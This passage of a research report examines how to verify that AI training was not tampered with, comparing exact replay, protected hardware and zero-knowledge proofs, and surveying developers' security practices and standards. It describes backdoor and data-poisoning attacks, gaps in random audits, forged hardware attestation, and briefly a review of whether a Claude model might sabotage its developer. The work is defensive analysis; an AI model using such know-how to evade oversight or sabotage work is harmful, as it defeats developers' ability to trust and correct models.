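4. It combines the totals from the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
5. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

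The computer needs to store only a few partial totals at a time, so a small machine can run the replay. The published hashes cover the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step, so a change to Adam's averages would show up, which it would not in OVIG.

Gensyn also wrote a rule telling the program to skip five steps when the gradients became unusually large, which happened twice in the run. An auditor can repeat a written rule exactly, but would need a separate record of an engineer's decision to drop a bad batch.

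### The cost of exact replay on any hardware

Gensyn compared its program with ordinary PyTorch training of the same design on the same text:

| Machines, with eight GPUs each | Ordinary PyTorch, tokens per second | RepOps, tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

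The gap narrows partly because the machines' slow network held back the faster program more. A better network might widen it again. The figures also exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the slowdown on six machines was about 6.7 times.

RepOps also had the advantage of using 8-bit numbers for much of its work, while PyTorch used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16 bits on one machine, RepOps was 12.2 times slower. The 8-bit format made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its final loss by about 0.2. OPEN-1B also averaged only 25.4 on tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Most of that gap may come from OPEN-1B training on a tenth as much text, and Gensyn says the slowdown was part of the reason it used so little.

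A training run the size of Grok 4 would cost $4.9 billion to $6.4 billion at 5.2 to 6.8 times the normal cost. A developer checking its own work on identical chips can replay it exactly for far less, and CertiSum may eventually reduce the cost of getting results from different chips to agree.

### How much of OPEN-1B has anyone checked?

Gensyn has reported only checks that it ran itself. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts. After each interruption, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared their hashes with those from the previous attempt. These checks are evidence that the cluster could reproduce its own work on the repeated steps, but they provide little evidence about whether outsiders would get the same results on other hardware.

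Anyone can check any step of the OPEN-1B training run, but Gensyn does not appear to have published how many steps independent auditors have replayed. The audited share of the run is therefore unknown.

Replaying the whole run would be affordable, at about $42,000 if a GPU-hour costs $2. At the single-machine speed in the table, one H100 could replay a typical step in about 15 minutes and the 100 steps between two checkpoints in about 25 hours. The run has about 810 such segments, so 810 people with one H100 each could cover it in roughly a day. Consumer graphics cards and laptops would take longer.

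Somebody would have to assign the segments, because 810 volunteers who each chose one at random would cover only about 63% of the run. Reaching every segment would take about 5,900 random audits on average. A false report of success would also leave a gap, so two unconnected people should replay each segment.

The gaps matter because an intruder could fit hundreds of poisoned documents into a single step. A step in the main part of the run contains about 4.7 million tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would take up less than a tenth of that. They spread their documents throughout training, though, so poisoning one step might not be enough to install a lasting backdoor.

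Auditors also depend on RepOps, which the paper calls "proprietary". None of them would detect a backdoor in RepOps, so a second library, written independently to the same arithmetic rules, would make the audits much stronger. The published record covers only pretraining, so it would not reveal tampering in a later stage.

### A brief intrusion at a large developer

Suppose an intruder gains access to a leading developer's cluster during a 100-day run and trains the model on a hidden task in one of 10,000 segments, leaving the others unchanged.

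| Scheme | What the verifier repeats | What the verifier has to trust | Would it catch the intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Chosen segments, with a tolerance | The tolerance and the choice of segments | Probably not |
| Proof-of-training-data | No training; it tests the checkpoints' memory | That the listed data is all the data | Probably not |
| Rounding logs, Verde | The whole run | At least one honest party with clean software | Yes, for the price of a second run |
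| OVIG | Random stretches, with a tolerance | Most of the committee, and the force of the deposit | Probably not |
| SciCheck | Random segments, with a tolerance | The verifier | Probably not |
| OPEN-1B's method | Any step, exactly | RepOps, and auditors who report honestly | Only if someone replays the altered segment |

The random checks fail here because 100 replays have only a 1% chance of including the altered segment. Better arithmetic can ensure that a verifier who replays that segment recognises the tampering, but it cannot make the verifier more likely to pick it.

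Exact records become much more useful once the developer learns of the break-in. If the security team knows that the intruder had access on one day, the developer can replay that day's training with clean software. For a run the size of Grok 4, this would cost about $9 million, compared with $940 million to replay the whole run. The replay would show whether the developer can keep the later checkpoints or has to restart from an earlier one.

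This works less well against a patient intruder. The SolarWinds attackers had access for well over a year, which could cover an entire training run.

### Checking a model whose data and weights are secret

Anyone can audit OPEN-1B because its weights are public and its data comes from four public collections. Leading developers usually keep their training data private, and many do the same with their weights. They can publish hashes, which would stop them from changing the record later, but outsiders cannot replay the training from hashes alone.

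Data is the easier part to protect, because a replay reveals only the documents in the chosen segments, but even that may be too much for some customers. Su and colleagues acknowledge that OVIG does not keep data private in a dispute, because the committee needs it for the replay. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on patient records might be unable to use such a committee.

Weights are harder to protect, because the verifier needs the full checkpoint from the start of the segment. A checkpoint from late in the run is almost the finished model. Sending it to a dozen auditors would create a dozen more places to steal it from, and a thief could use it to prepare a tampered version. Developers would therefore be most reluctant to share late checkpoints, even though auditors need them most, since the last segments are the most likely place to hide a lasting change.

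A developer could instead bring a few auditors to an isolated cluster, as Shavit proposed for government inspections. The auditors would need to choose the segments, install their own copy of the training software and confirm that the cluster runs it. If the developer controlled all three steps, it could show them a false replay. Far fewer people could take part than in a public audit, so customers would have to trust that the auditors were competent and independent.

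## Can hardware or cryptographic proofs replace replay?

In replay, a verifier repeats part of the training, usually with access to the trainer's data and checkpoints. Trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs avoid this. A trusted execution environment runs the training in a protected area of the hardware, which signs a report of the program it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically, without revealing the data or weights, that a calculation followed stated rules. Protected hardware slows training on a single eight-GPU machine by 11–13% in typical settings, but researchers broke several versions of it in 2025 and 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs require much less trust, but they take far too much computation to use for pretraining a large model.

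### How protected hardware reports on a training job

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company's software can read and change a customer's program while it runs. Intel's TDX prevents this by encrypting the memory of a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs and encrypts the links between them, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

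Suppose Ana fine-tunes her support model on eight rented GPUs:

1. Ana builds a disk image for the virtual machine from reviewed code. She computes its measurement, a hash of what the hardware will load at launch. Ben builds the same image himself and gets the same value, 52ac.
2. The cloud company starts the image, and Intel's hardware measures it.
3. The GPUs start in protected mode and sign reports of their own. They release the keys for their encrypted links only after those reports pass a check.
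4. Ana requests a signed report from the processor. It contains 52ac, and the signature traces back to Intel, so she sends the key that unlocks her training data.
5. The program hashes the starting checkpoint and the dataset, then trains the model. The processor encrypts each batch on its way to the GPUs, and the GPUs encrypt the gradients they exchange.
6. The program hashes the finished weights and puts the hashes of its inputs and outputs into a second report, which the hardware signs.
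7. Ben checks the signature, compares the measurement with 52ac, and compares the other hashes with the dataset he approved and the weights he received.

With an ordinary signed record, Ben has to trust whoever runs the training platform. With hardware attestation, the cloud company's administrators cannot sign a false report unless they break the hardware. If malware like SUNSPOT were in the image, it would change the measurement, and if it were in the cloud company's software, it could not reach the program's memory.

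### What a valid report can miss

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's equivalent of TDX, states the main limit: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If a library in Ana's image contains Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code, so does Ben's copy. Both copies give 52ac, and the hardware signs an accurate report even though the model is backdoored. A poisoned dataset also passes once Ben has approved its hash.

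The measurement also describes only the start of the job. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker could exploit a flaw in a library such as PyTorch after launch and replace the weights in memory without changing the measurement. Their system, EVOLVE, checks the program's memory writes and function calls as it runs, and records whether anything other than the requested operation touched the output. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with a decision tree and 2.13 times as long with a small neural network. They tested EVOLVE on answering requests, not on training, and it would not detect a backdoor inside the approved operation.

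### The cost of protected training

Protection slows the GPU's own arithmetic very little. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that leaves a chip, so it depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Training on one GPU should therefore lose little speed, but Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests timed only model serving. Serving slowed by less than 1% with improved software and by 35–39% without it.

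*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured much larger slowdowns when training used several GPUs. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs added up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With four GPUs, each piece makes three hops to collect the sum and three more to share it. At every hop, the sender has to encrypt the piece, and the receiver has to decrypt it and check that nobody changed it. To overlap communication with calculation, PyTorch normally sends many small messages, which multiplies this work. Sending fewer, larger messages removed most of the delay.

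| Training job | GPUs | Time per step, compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Lee and colleagues' models | 4 | 8.68 times |
| GPT-2-XL, default message size | 4 | 41.6 times |
| GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 4 | 3.03 times |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 1.13 times |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 1.24 times |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 1.11 times |

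The last three rows come from Asad and Grunseid, who used NVIDIA's B200 chips. They also divided the models among the GPUs instead of copying them to each one, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from newer hardware.

Asad and Grunseid's eight GPUs were all in one machine. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about 2,000 times as many, and training on that scale depends on fast links between machines. Protected mode blocks the usual direct route from a GPU to the network, so data has to go through the main processor at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. For the 41-billion-parameter model, sharing 16-bit gradients among many machines this way might add 2 to 4 seconds to a 15.8-second step, unless the program could overlap the transfer with other work. This is a rough calculation, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines. A newer standard, TDISP, could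 restore the direct route, but their system did not support it yet.

Protected mode may also complicate exact replay. It disables one communication shortcut and makes the GPU's timing functions unreliable, so software may choose different kernels. A verifier might need to use machines in protected mode, or fix the choice of kernels, to reproduce the same bits.

### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

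The TEE.fail attack, which became public in October 2025, let attackers forge the signed report itself. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, costing under $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way each time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. From these repeats they recovered the key that Intel's signatures depend on, using a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any program. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a report from another computer, while their own GPU work ran with no protection.

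In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a small device they built that makes writes to memory disappear, so the processor continues with old data. It can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD hardware and forge attestation reports on Intel's. For anyone checking a model's history, forged reports are worse than leaked data, because a valid report no longer shows that protected training took place.

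Intel and AMD do not promise to prevent such attacks. Intel left its earlier position on physical attacks unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD ruled out mitigations for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update. They suggest accepting reports only from processors in known, secure locations. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside research.

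Other attacks need no device:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software can extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its report-signing keys.
- *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud operator can read and change an AMD virtual machine's protected memory, or forge its reports.
- *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, leaks data from AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD has assigned it an official vulnerability number.

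An attacker can also leave the report intact and redirect the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that a customer can verify a genuine protected machine but then send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. In Ana's case, the attacker could obtain the key to her training data in step 4.

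How much these attacks matter depends on who Ben is worried about. An intruder who broke in over the internet cannot attach a device to the memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres offer more resistance to physical attacks, so software attacks are a greater danger there. But if Ben is a government inspector who distrusts the developer, the developer may own the machines and be able to open them at any time. Atlas, Intel's system for recording a training pipeline, leaves physical and side-channel attacks out of scope. Ben also has to trust the chip makers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis, calls NVIDIA's part of the system "proprietary and highly complex", which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

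### What a zero-knowledge proof of training shows

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on who owns the machine. The trainer first publishes the model design, the settings, and commitments to the dataset and starting weights. The proof then shows that running the stated training steps on the committed data produces the committed final weights. The verifier can confirm this without seeing the data, the weights or the intermediate values.

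The proof works by turning each step into equations and checking them at random points. A simple check on matrix multiplication shows the idea. Suppose Ana claims that A × B = C, where:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

Ben picks the random numbers (1, 3). Multiplying B by them gives (23, 31), and multiplying A by that result gives (85, 193). Multiplying C by (1, 3) also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes. If Ana had changed the 50 in C to 51, C would have given (85, 196). For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. A real proof uses a similar check on committed numbers that Ben cannot see, and the random values come from a range so large that a false result has almost no chance of passing.

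Some operations, such as exponentials, do not fit these equations. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles them with public tables of 65,536 entries, and the trainer proves that every input-output pair appears in the right table. The calculations also use whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, so a developer has to train with this arithmetic from the start to get a proof of the exact weights it releases.

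The proof is slow to generate because it has to cover every prediction, gradient and optimizer update. The trainer must commit to the intermediate values, which requires much slower arithmetic than computing them. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite proofs for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training.

### The largest proofs so far

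zkLoRA covers the largest training step: an update to a 13-billion-parameter language model called OPT-13B. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters. Proving one update from one training example took 249 seconds on one GPU, and creating the commitments took another 554. A verifier could check the result in 3.7 seconds.

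Proofs that cover changes to all of a model's weights have been demonstrated on much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. The paper considers proving every step impractical for a large language model. Its own system proves only how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chose after the trainer had committed to the weights.

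| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time | Size of published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments | 1.63 MB proof |
| zkLoRA | One adapter update from one example | 13 billion, mostly frozen | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour for a one-time commitment | 17–20 MB proof for models of 1.1–1.5 billion |

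zkLLMPoT's times add up operations that Liang and colleagues measured separately. The method could show that a developer did not substitute a different model during an audit. It would not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to choose text containing the trigger.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs of adapter training, at 16.8 seconds a step. Its standard step uses 64 examples, whereas zkLoRA needed 278 seconds for a single example on a model with 3 billion parameters. The two results are hard to reconcile, so zkLoRA is a safer basis for estimates. The newer method combines the proofs for all the steps into one 4.1 MB file that a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. The paper also reports that proving training of all the weights still takes a lot of computation.

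DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as the model in zkLoRA and 100,000 times as many as the one in Kaizen. The difference in the amount of training is much larger. If zkLoRA's single example had 2,000 tokens, the update took at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. A run the size of Grok 4 takes 5 × 10²⁶, more than a trillion times as many. At zkLoRA's speed and $2 per GPU-hour, proving that run would cost about $1.4 trillion, or 1,500 times as much as repeating it. Larger batches and better methods could reduce the cost, but proving would have to become more than a thousand times cheaper to match a second run.

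A trainer could instead prove only a random sample of steps, but this would miss most brief intrusions, as replaying a sample does. At the same rate, proving one of 10,000 segments of the Grok 4 run would cost about $140 million, compared with $94,000 to replay that segment.

### Hardware reports, proofs and replay compared

| | Hardware report | Zero-knowledge proof | Replay of random segments |
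|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 11–24% on eight GPUs; unknown for large clusters | About 13 minutes per example for adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model; out of reach for pretraining | Roughly the share of the run replayed; 14.3% in Su and colleagues' system |
| Trust required | Chip makers, and anyone with physical access to the machines | The cryptography and the verifier's software | The verifier's machines and software |
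| Secrecy | Hides data and weights from the machines' operator, unless an attack succeeds | Hides data and weights from everyone except the trainer | Shows the verifier the checkpoints and data for the chosen segments |
| Brief tampering from outside the program | Prevents it, unless the attacker can break the hardware | Catches it if the proof covers every step | Catches it only in a replayed segment |
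| Takeover of the running program | Usually misses it | Catches any false result | Catches it only in a replayed segment |
| Backdoor in approved code | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the verifier uses different, clean code |
| Poisoned data in the approved dataset | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

For a developer that mainly fears remote intruders, hardware reports and replay work well together. The hardware reports cover every step of the run, including the 99% that replaying a random 1% would skip. Replaying the final segments with separately built software could expose a takeover that the hardware reports missed. An outsider who distrusts the developer should put more weight on replay, because the developer has the physical access needed to forge a hardware report.

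Zero-knowledge proofs suit small jobs with very sensitive data, such as a hospital training an adapter on 1,000 patient records. At zkLoRA's speed, proving one pass through those records on a 13-billion-parameter model would take one GPU about nine days and cost roughly $450.

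## What do AI developers and standards bodies do now?

Leading AI developers publish far more about preventing theft of their models than about preventing tampering with them. Some of their controls help with both, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone can access the weights. Google keeps unreviewed programs off its production systems, and Anthropic has a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer. Nearly all the evidence for these controls comes from the companies themselves, and most official guidance on tampering is voluntary.

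### Google's authorization system

Google runs its services on Borg, software that assigns programs to machines in its data centres. A system called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) decides which programs Borg may run. Google built it because the risk of a malicious employee grows with the company, and because an outsider could tamper with code from an employee's hacked computer. Chaudhuri and colleagues list the conditions it enforces:

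- Several people have reviewed and approved the code.
- An approved build system, hardened against tampering, built the program.
- A record identifies all the source code that went into the build, and any later change to the record would show.
- No single person can change the settings of the job that runs the program.

Suppose an engineer changes the loss code of a training program, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did. If BAB covers the training job, Borg will not run the new version until colleagues approve it. The engineer would need an accomplice, a change subtle enough to pass review, or a way to alter the program after it starts. The last is easier in training than in most software, because staff can often add code during a run.

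Google released a version of BAB's rules to other organisations in 2021 as SLSA. In April 2024 it was still adopting signed provenance records to apply the rules to its own models. These records tie each model to the service account that trained it, and a service account belongs to an application rather than a person. An insider who overwrote the weights could not sign the replacement as that account, so Google would notice the change. But malicious code already running inside the training job could use the right account, much as TanStack's attacker used the project's real release process.

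Chaudhuri and colleagues found that provenance is hard to add to existing training work. They describe three ways to collect it:

- The libraries that read datasets and save checkpoints can log each file, but staff have many other ways to read and write files.
- Low-level system logs already cover every file access, but matching their entries to particular models and datasets is difficult.
- A sandbox can limit a job to a declared list of inputs and outputs, but the company has to make every team use it.

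Google was exploring the second method because it already logged data access thoroughly. It also gave every version of a model or dataset its own identifier and stored its SHA-256 hash. Google does not appear to have said since then whether it checks signed records for all its models.

### OpenAI's rules for access and changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out how the company handles models with dangerous capabilities. Once a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". OpenAI also commits to vetting its suppliers and software libraries continuously.

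OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, gives more detail on how it protects weights. OpenAI encrypts them, logs access, and requires approval from more than one person. It also screens employees and contractors and, by default, restricts what running models can send out of their isolated environments.

Encryption and limits on outgoing data mostly protect against theft. Approvals and logs also help against tampering if they cover changes to the weights as well as access to them. Neither document's list of security measures includes signed checkpoints or a hash check before a model goes into service. OpenAI calls the newer list non-exhaustive, so it may use both measures without listing them.

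According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* covers isolating models during research and monitoring their behaviour inside the company. Such monitoring could catch a tampered model that misbehaved during internal use, but it would not show who had altered the model or when.

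### Anthropic's checks on served models

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals and reports progress on them. One goal aimed to address weight swaps by linking each model output to a specific set of weights. Anthropic explains in *Previous goals* that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers.

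By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype of this check working on its production systems. It had also begun signing all internal token traffic so that its systems can detect changes to a model's inputs and outputs in transit. This has revealed one rare, harmless glitch.

Anthropic has not published how the prototype works. One possible method is to rerun some requests on a trusted copy of the weights and compare the results. Suppose an intruder sends one request in 1,000 to an altered model, and the developer rechecks one request in 100. Out of a million requests, the altered model would answer about 1,000, and the developer would recheck about 10 of those. This makes random checks more useful here than in training, where an intruder may need to act only once. The checks would detect the altered model only if its outputs differed from the approved model's by more than ordinary rounding error.

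This check protects a model only after approval. If someone poisoned the training data, the outputs would still come from the approved weights and pass the check. Anthropic's plans for training are less advanced. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models manipulated training. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete most of a list of security improvements meant to protect its weights and training. It has redacted parts of the Roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

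As a broader check on training data, Anthropic used to review a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a recent repeat again found nothing. These results are only weak evidence against poisoning, because Anthropic was looking for serious conflicts that Claude itself could recognise, and a sample can easily miss a few hundred documents written to look harmless.

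The 2025 safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta also treat security mainly as protection against theft. The next table sorts the measures most relevant to tampering by how far each company says it has got in implementing them.

| Developer | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Only reviewed, verifiably built programs run in production | In use |
| Google | Signed provenance for models | Being adopted in April 2024 |
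| OpenAI | Approval by several people for access to weights | In use |
| OpenAI | Approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure | Required for models at the High level |
| Anthropic | Signed internal token traffic | In use |
| Anthropic | Check that outputs come from specific weights | Prototype on production systems |
| Anthropic | Central records of AI development | Planned for January 2027 |
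| Anthropic | Wider hardening of internal systems | Planned for July 2027 |

### What have outsiders checked?

OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. For both, auditors check whether a company has suitable security controls and follows them. They do not normally retrace a model's training or compare its weights with an earlier record, so a clean audit is not evidence that the model is free of tampering.

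Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The review covered harmful acts by the model, not changes that other people might make to it.

More direct tests are possible. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written after the 2025 revision, the critic ailabwatch asked for external audits and for concrete statements about which attacks skilled testers had tried without success. The critic also complained that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents. That complaint is now partly out of date, since OpenAI published accounts of the Axios and TanStack incidents in 2026.

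In November 2026 OpenAI announced a plan for researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, to use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The announcement gives no results. A useful result on tampering would describe an attempt by testers to swap the weights of a test deployment, including how far they got and how long the security team took to notice.

### NIST's guidance

In SP 800-218A, its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST extends its general advice on secure software development. It asks developers to protect weights and training data from unauthorised changes, and to check the integrity of data before training on it. In May 2025, CISA and partner agencies gave similar advice on data, recommending hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. Neither document binds private developers.

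NIST is now writing more detailed guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. Its *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project (the name included "Securing AI Systems" until 2026) will cover the integrity of training data, model weights and settings. In January, NIST (2026) published a draft outline for organisations that use predictive AI. The outline assumes that a breach would have a moderate impact, the middle of three grades in the US government's scheme. That may suit a company that uses AI to forecast sales, but not a developer whose model writes code for governments.

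The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a more specific set of controls. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 Coverage Analysis* compares these controls with NIST's catalogue and finds that the catalogue only partially covers model integrity. The Alliance's controls also require cryptographic model signing, detection of tampering with weights, and integrity checks on model outputs. They apply only to organisations that adopt them.

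### Security Level 5

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers according to the attackers they could withstand. In a conference talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) describes these attackers as amateurs at Level 1, criminal syndicates or insiders at Level 3, and a state that has made the developer a priority target at Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 or moving into Level 3. That personal guess is now more than a year old.

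The group's work led to a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which also builds on NIST's catalogue. The June 2026 update has 43 controls and aims to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because developers have to plan those years ahead.

Some of the proposed defences work far better against theft than against tampering. *Security Architecture*, part of the same SL5 work, calls for physical limits on how much data can leave the protected area that holds the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying out the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 23 days. But an intruder who wants to reverse the model's training needs to change only one character in the optimizer's code. The building requirements also depend on whether the developer worries only about theft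 of weights and keys or also about sabotage, so a developer could follow the theft-only version and have weaker physical protection against tampering.

### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. It shows what compliance might look like, though METR warns that it may not fully follow the code. For unreleased weights, it calls for encryption and limits on unmonitored access inside the company. OpenAI's framework, written for the same code, has a similar section. Protecting only unreleased weights makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal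 a model that anyone can download. An open model still needs protection against changes before its release and on the sites that distribute it.

California's law on frontier AI addresses tampering more directly. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and must then follow what they published. They choose their own methods, so a developer can comply without signing checkpoints or replaying any training.

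| Source | What it asks for on integrity | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Protection of weights and data from unauthorised changes | No |
| NIST's overlays | Controls for data, weights and settings, still being written | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Signed models and detection of altered weights | Only those that adopt it |
| SL5 standard | Defence against the most capable states | No |
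| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models | Yes; the code is one way to comply |
| California's frontier AI law | Published practices against modification and transfer of weights | Yes, for large developers |

### Does integrity get too little attention?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that it does. An outage costs a company money at once, so companies already work hard to keep their models available. Confidentiality has RAND's framework. Integrity had no equivalent when they wrote, and they doubt that market pressure alone will pay for the missing research. They want the US government to take four steps:

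1. Have intelligence agencies attack developers' infrastructure in authorised exercises, while private security companies try to poison leading models.
2. Have NIST write voluntary technical frameworks for protecting AI systems throughout development and use.
3. Set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies share information about threats.
4. Fund research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

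NIST's overlays could supply part of the second step. The exercises would probably add the most, because developers have published few results from outside attacks on their training systems.

The argument for putting theft first is that a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Thiergart notes that a thief can also remove the safety training. But Thiergart thinks sabotage will matter more as AI begins to automate AI research, because a rival that has already caught up gains much more from slowing its competitor than from stealing a model. If progress is fast enough, a developer that loses weeks to sabotage might never regain its lead.

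Other security staff may want to fix ordinary weaknesses before building special defenses against tampering. Anthropic made this choice in May 2026, when it delayed the first phase of a study of extreme security measures by four and a half months so that staff could work on general improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. Past attacks support that order. LiteLLM's second breach began with a key that nobody had cancelled, and better training records would not have stopped it.

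Ordinary security should come first, because a stolen account can lead to theft or tampering. But Banerjee and Aarne are right that preventing theft will not produce some of the defences needed against tampering. A developer worried only about theft has no reason to compare served weights with an approved hash, keep separate copies of its datasets, or plant known bad samples to test its filters.

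### The cost to research

Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their proposals would slow researchers down, and that this keeps companies from adopting them. Some could also weaken security. For example, if a developer divides its data filters among teams that may not share details, attackers learn less from any one insider, but the filters may get worse and the few people who understand the whole system gain more power. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government security clearances take too long.

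Anthropic has been running real workloads in isolated test environments to measure the loss. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to serve some models from isolated environments in the near future. Serving models is easier to isolate than research because researchers constantly change their code.

Google's experience suggests that the effort build security requires depends heavily on its design. Google's build service signs provenance records automatically, so programmers can work as before, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the overhead for teams as minimal. Google also introduced its rules in small steps over several years. Training research is less uniform than ordinary software development, so the same approach would probably take more work there.

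Computing overhead seems to be a smaller obstacle. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20%, and NVIDIA reports about 2% for deterministic training.

AI agents could reduce the staff time needed to review changes. For example, if a training cluster receives 2,000 code and settings changes a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes, people would need 500 hours a week to review them all. If agents could safely clear 90% of the changes, people would need only 50 hours. Anthropic has some evidence that automation can replace slow security work. In tests of its biological weapons filters, its automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. However, those tests did not cover the review of training code.

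Agents also create a new weakness in approval rules. If the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it run on the same weights, tampering with those weights can compromise both. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. An AI company could do the same for its most sensitive changes, but it would have to let a competitor's model read its code.

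### Executives who can override the rules

Approval rules give the least protection against the people who can change them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on whether to release a model. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

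These rules set out who accepts the risk of a release, and they do not give an executive permission to edit weights. But if the technical controls fall under the same chain of command, an executive could order staff to skip a check or could replace anyone who refuses. A serving system that rejects any model without two valid signatures would be harder to override if one of the keys belongs to someone outside the executive's control and no single administrator can switch off the requirement.

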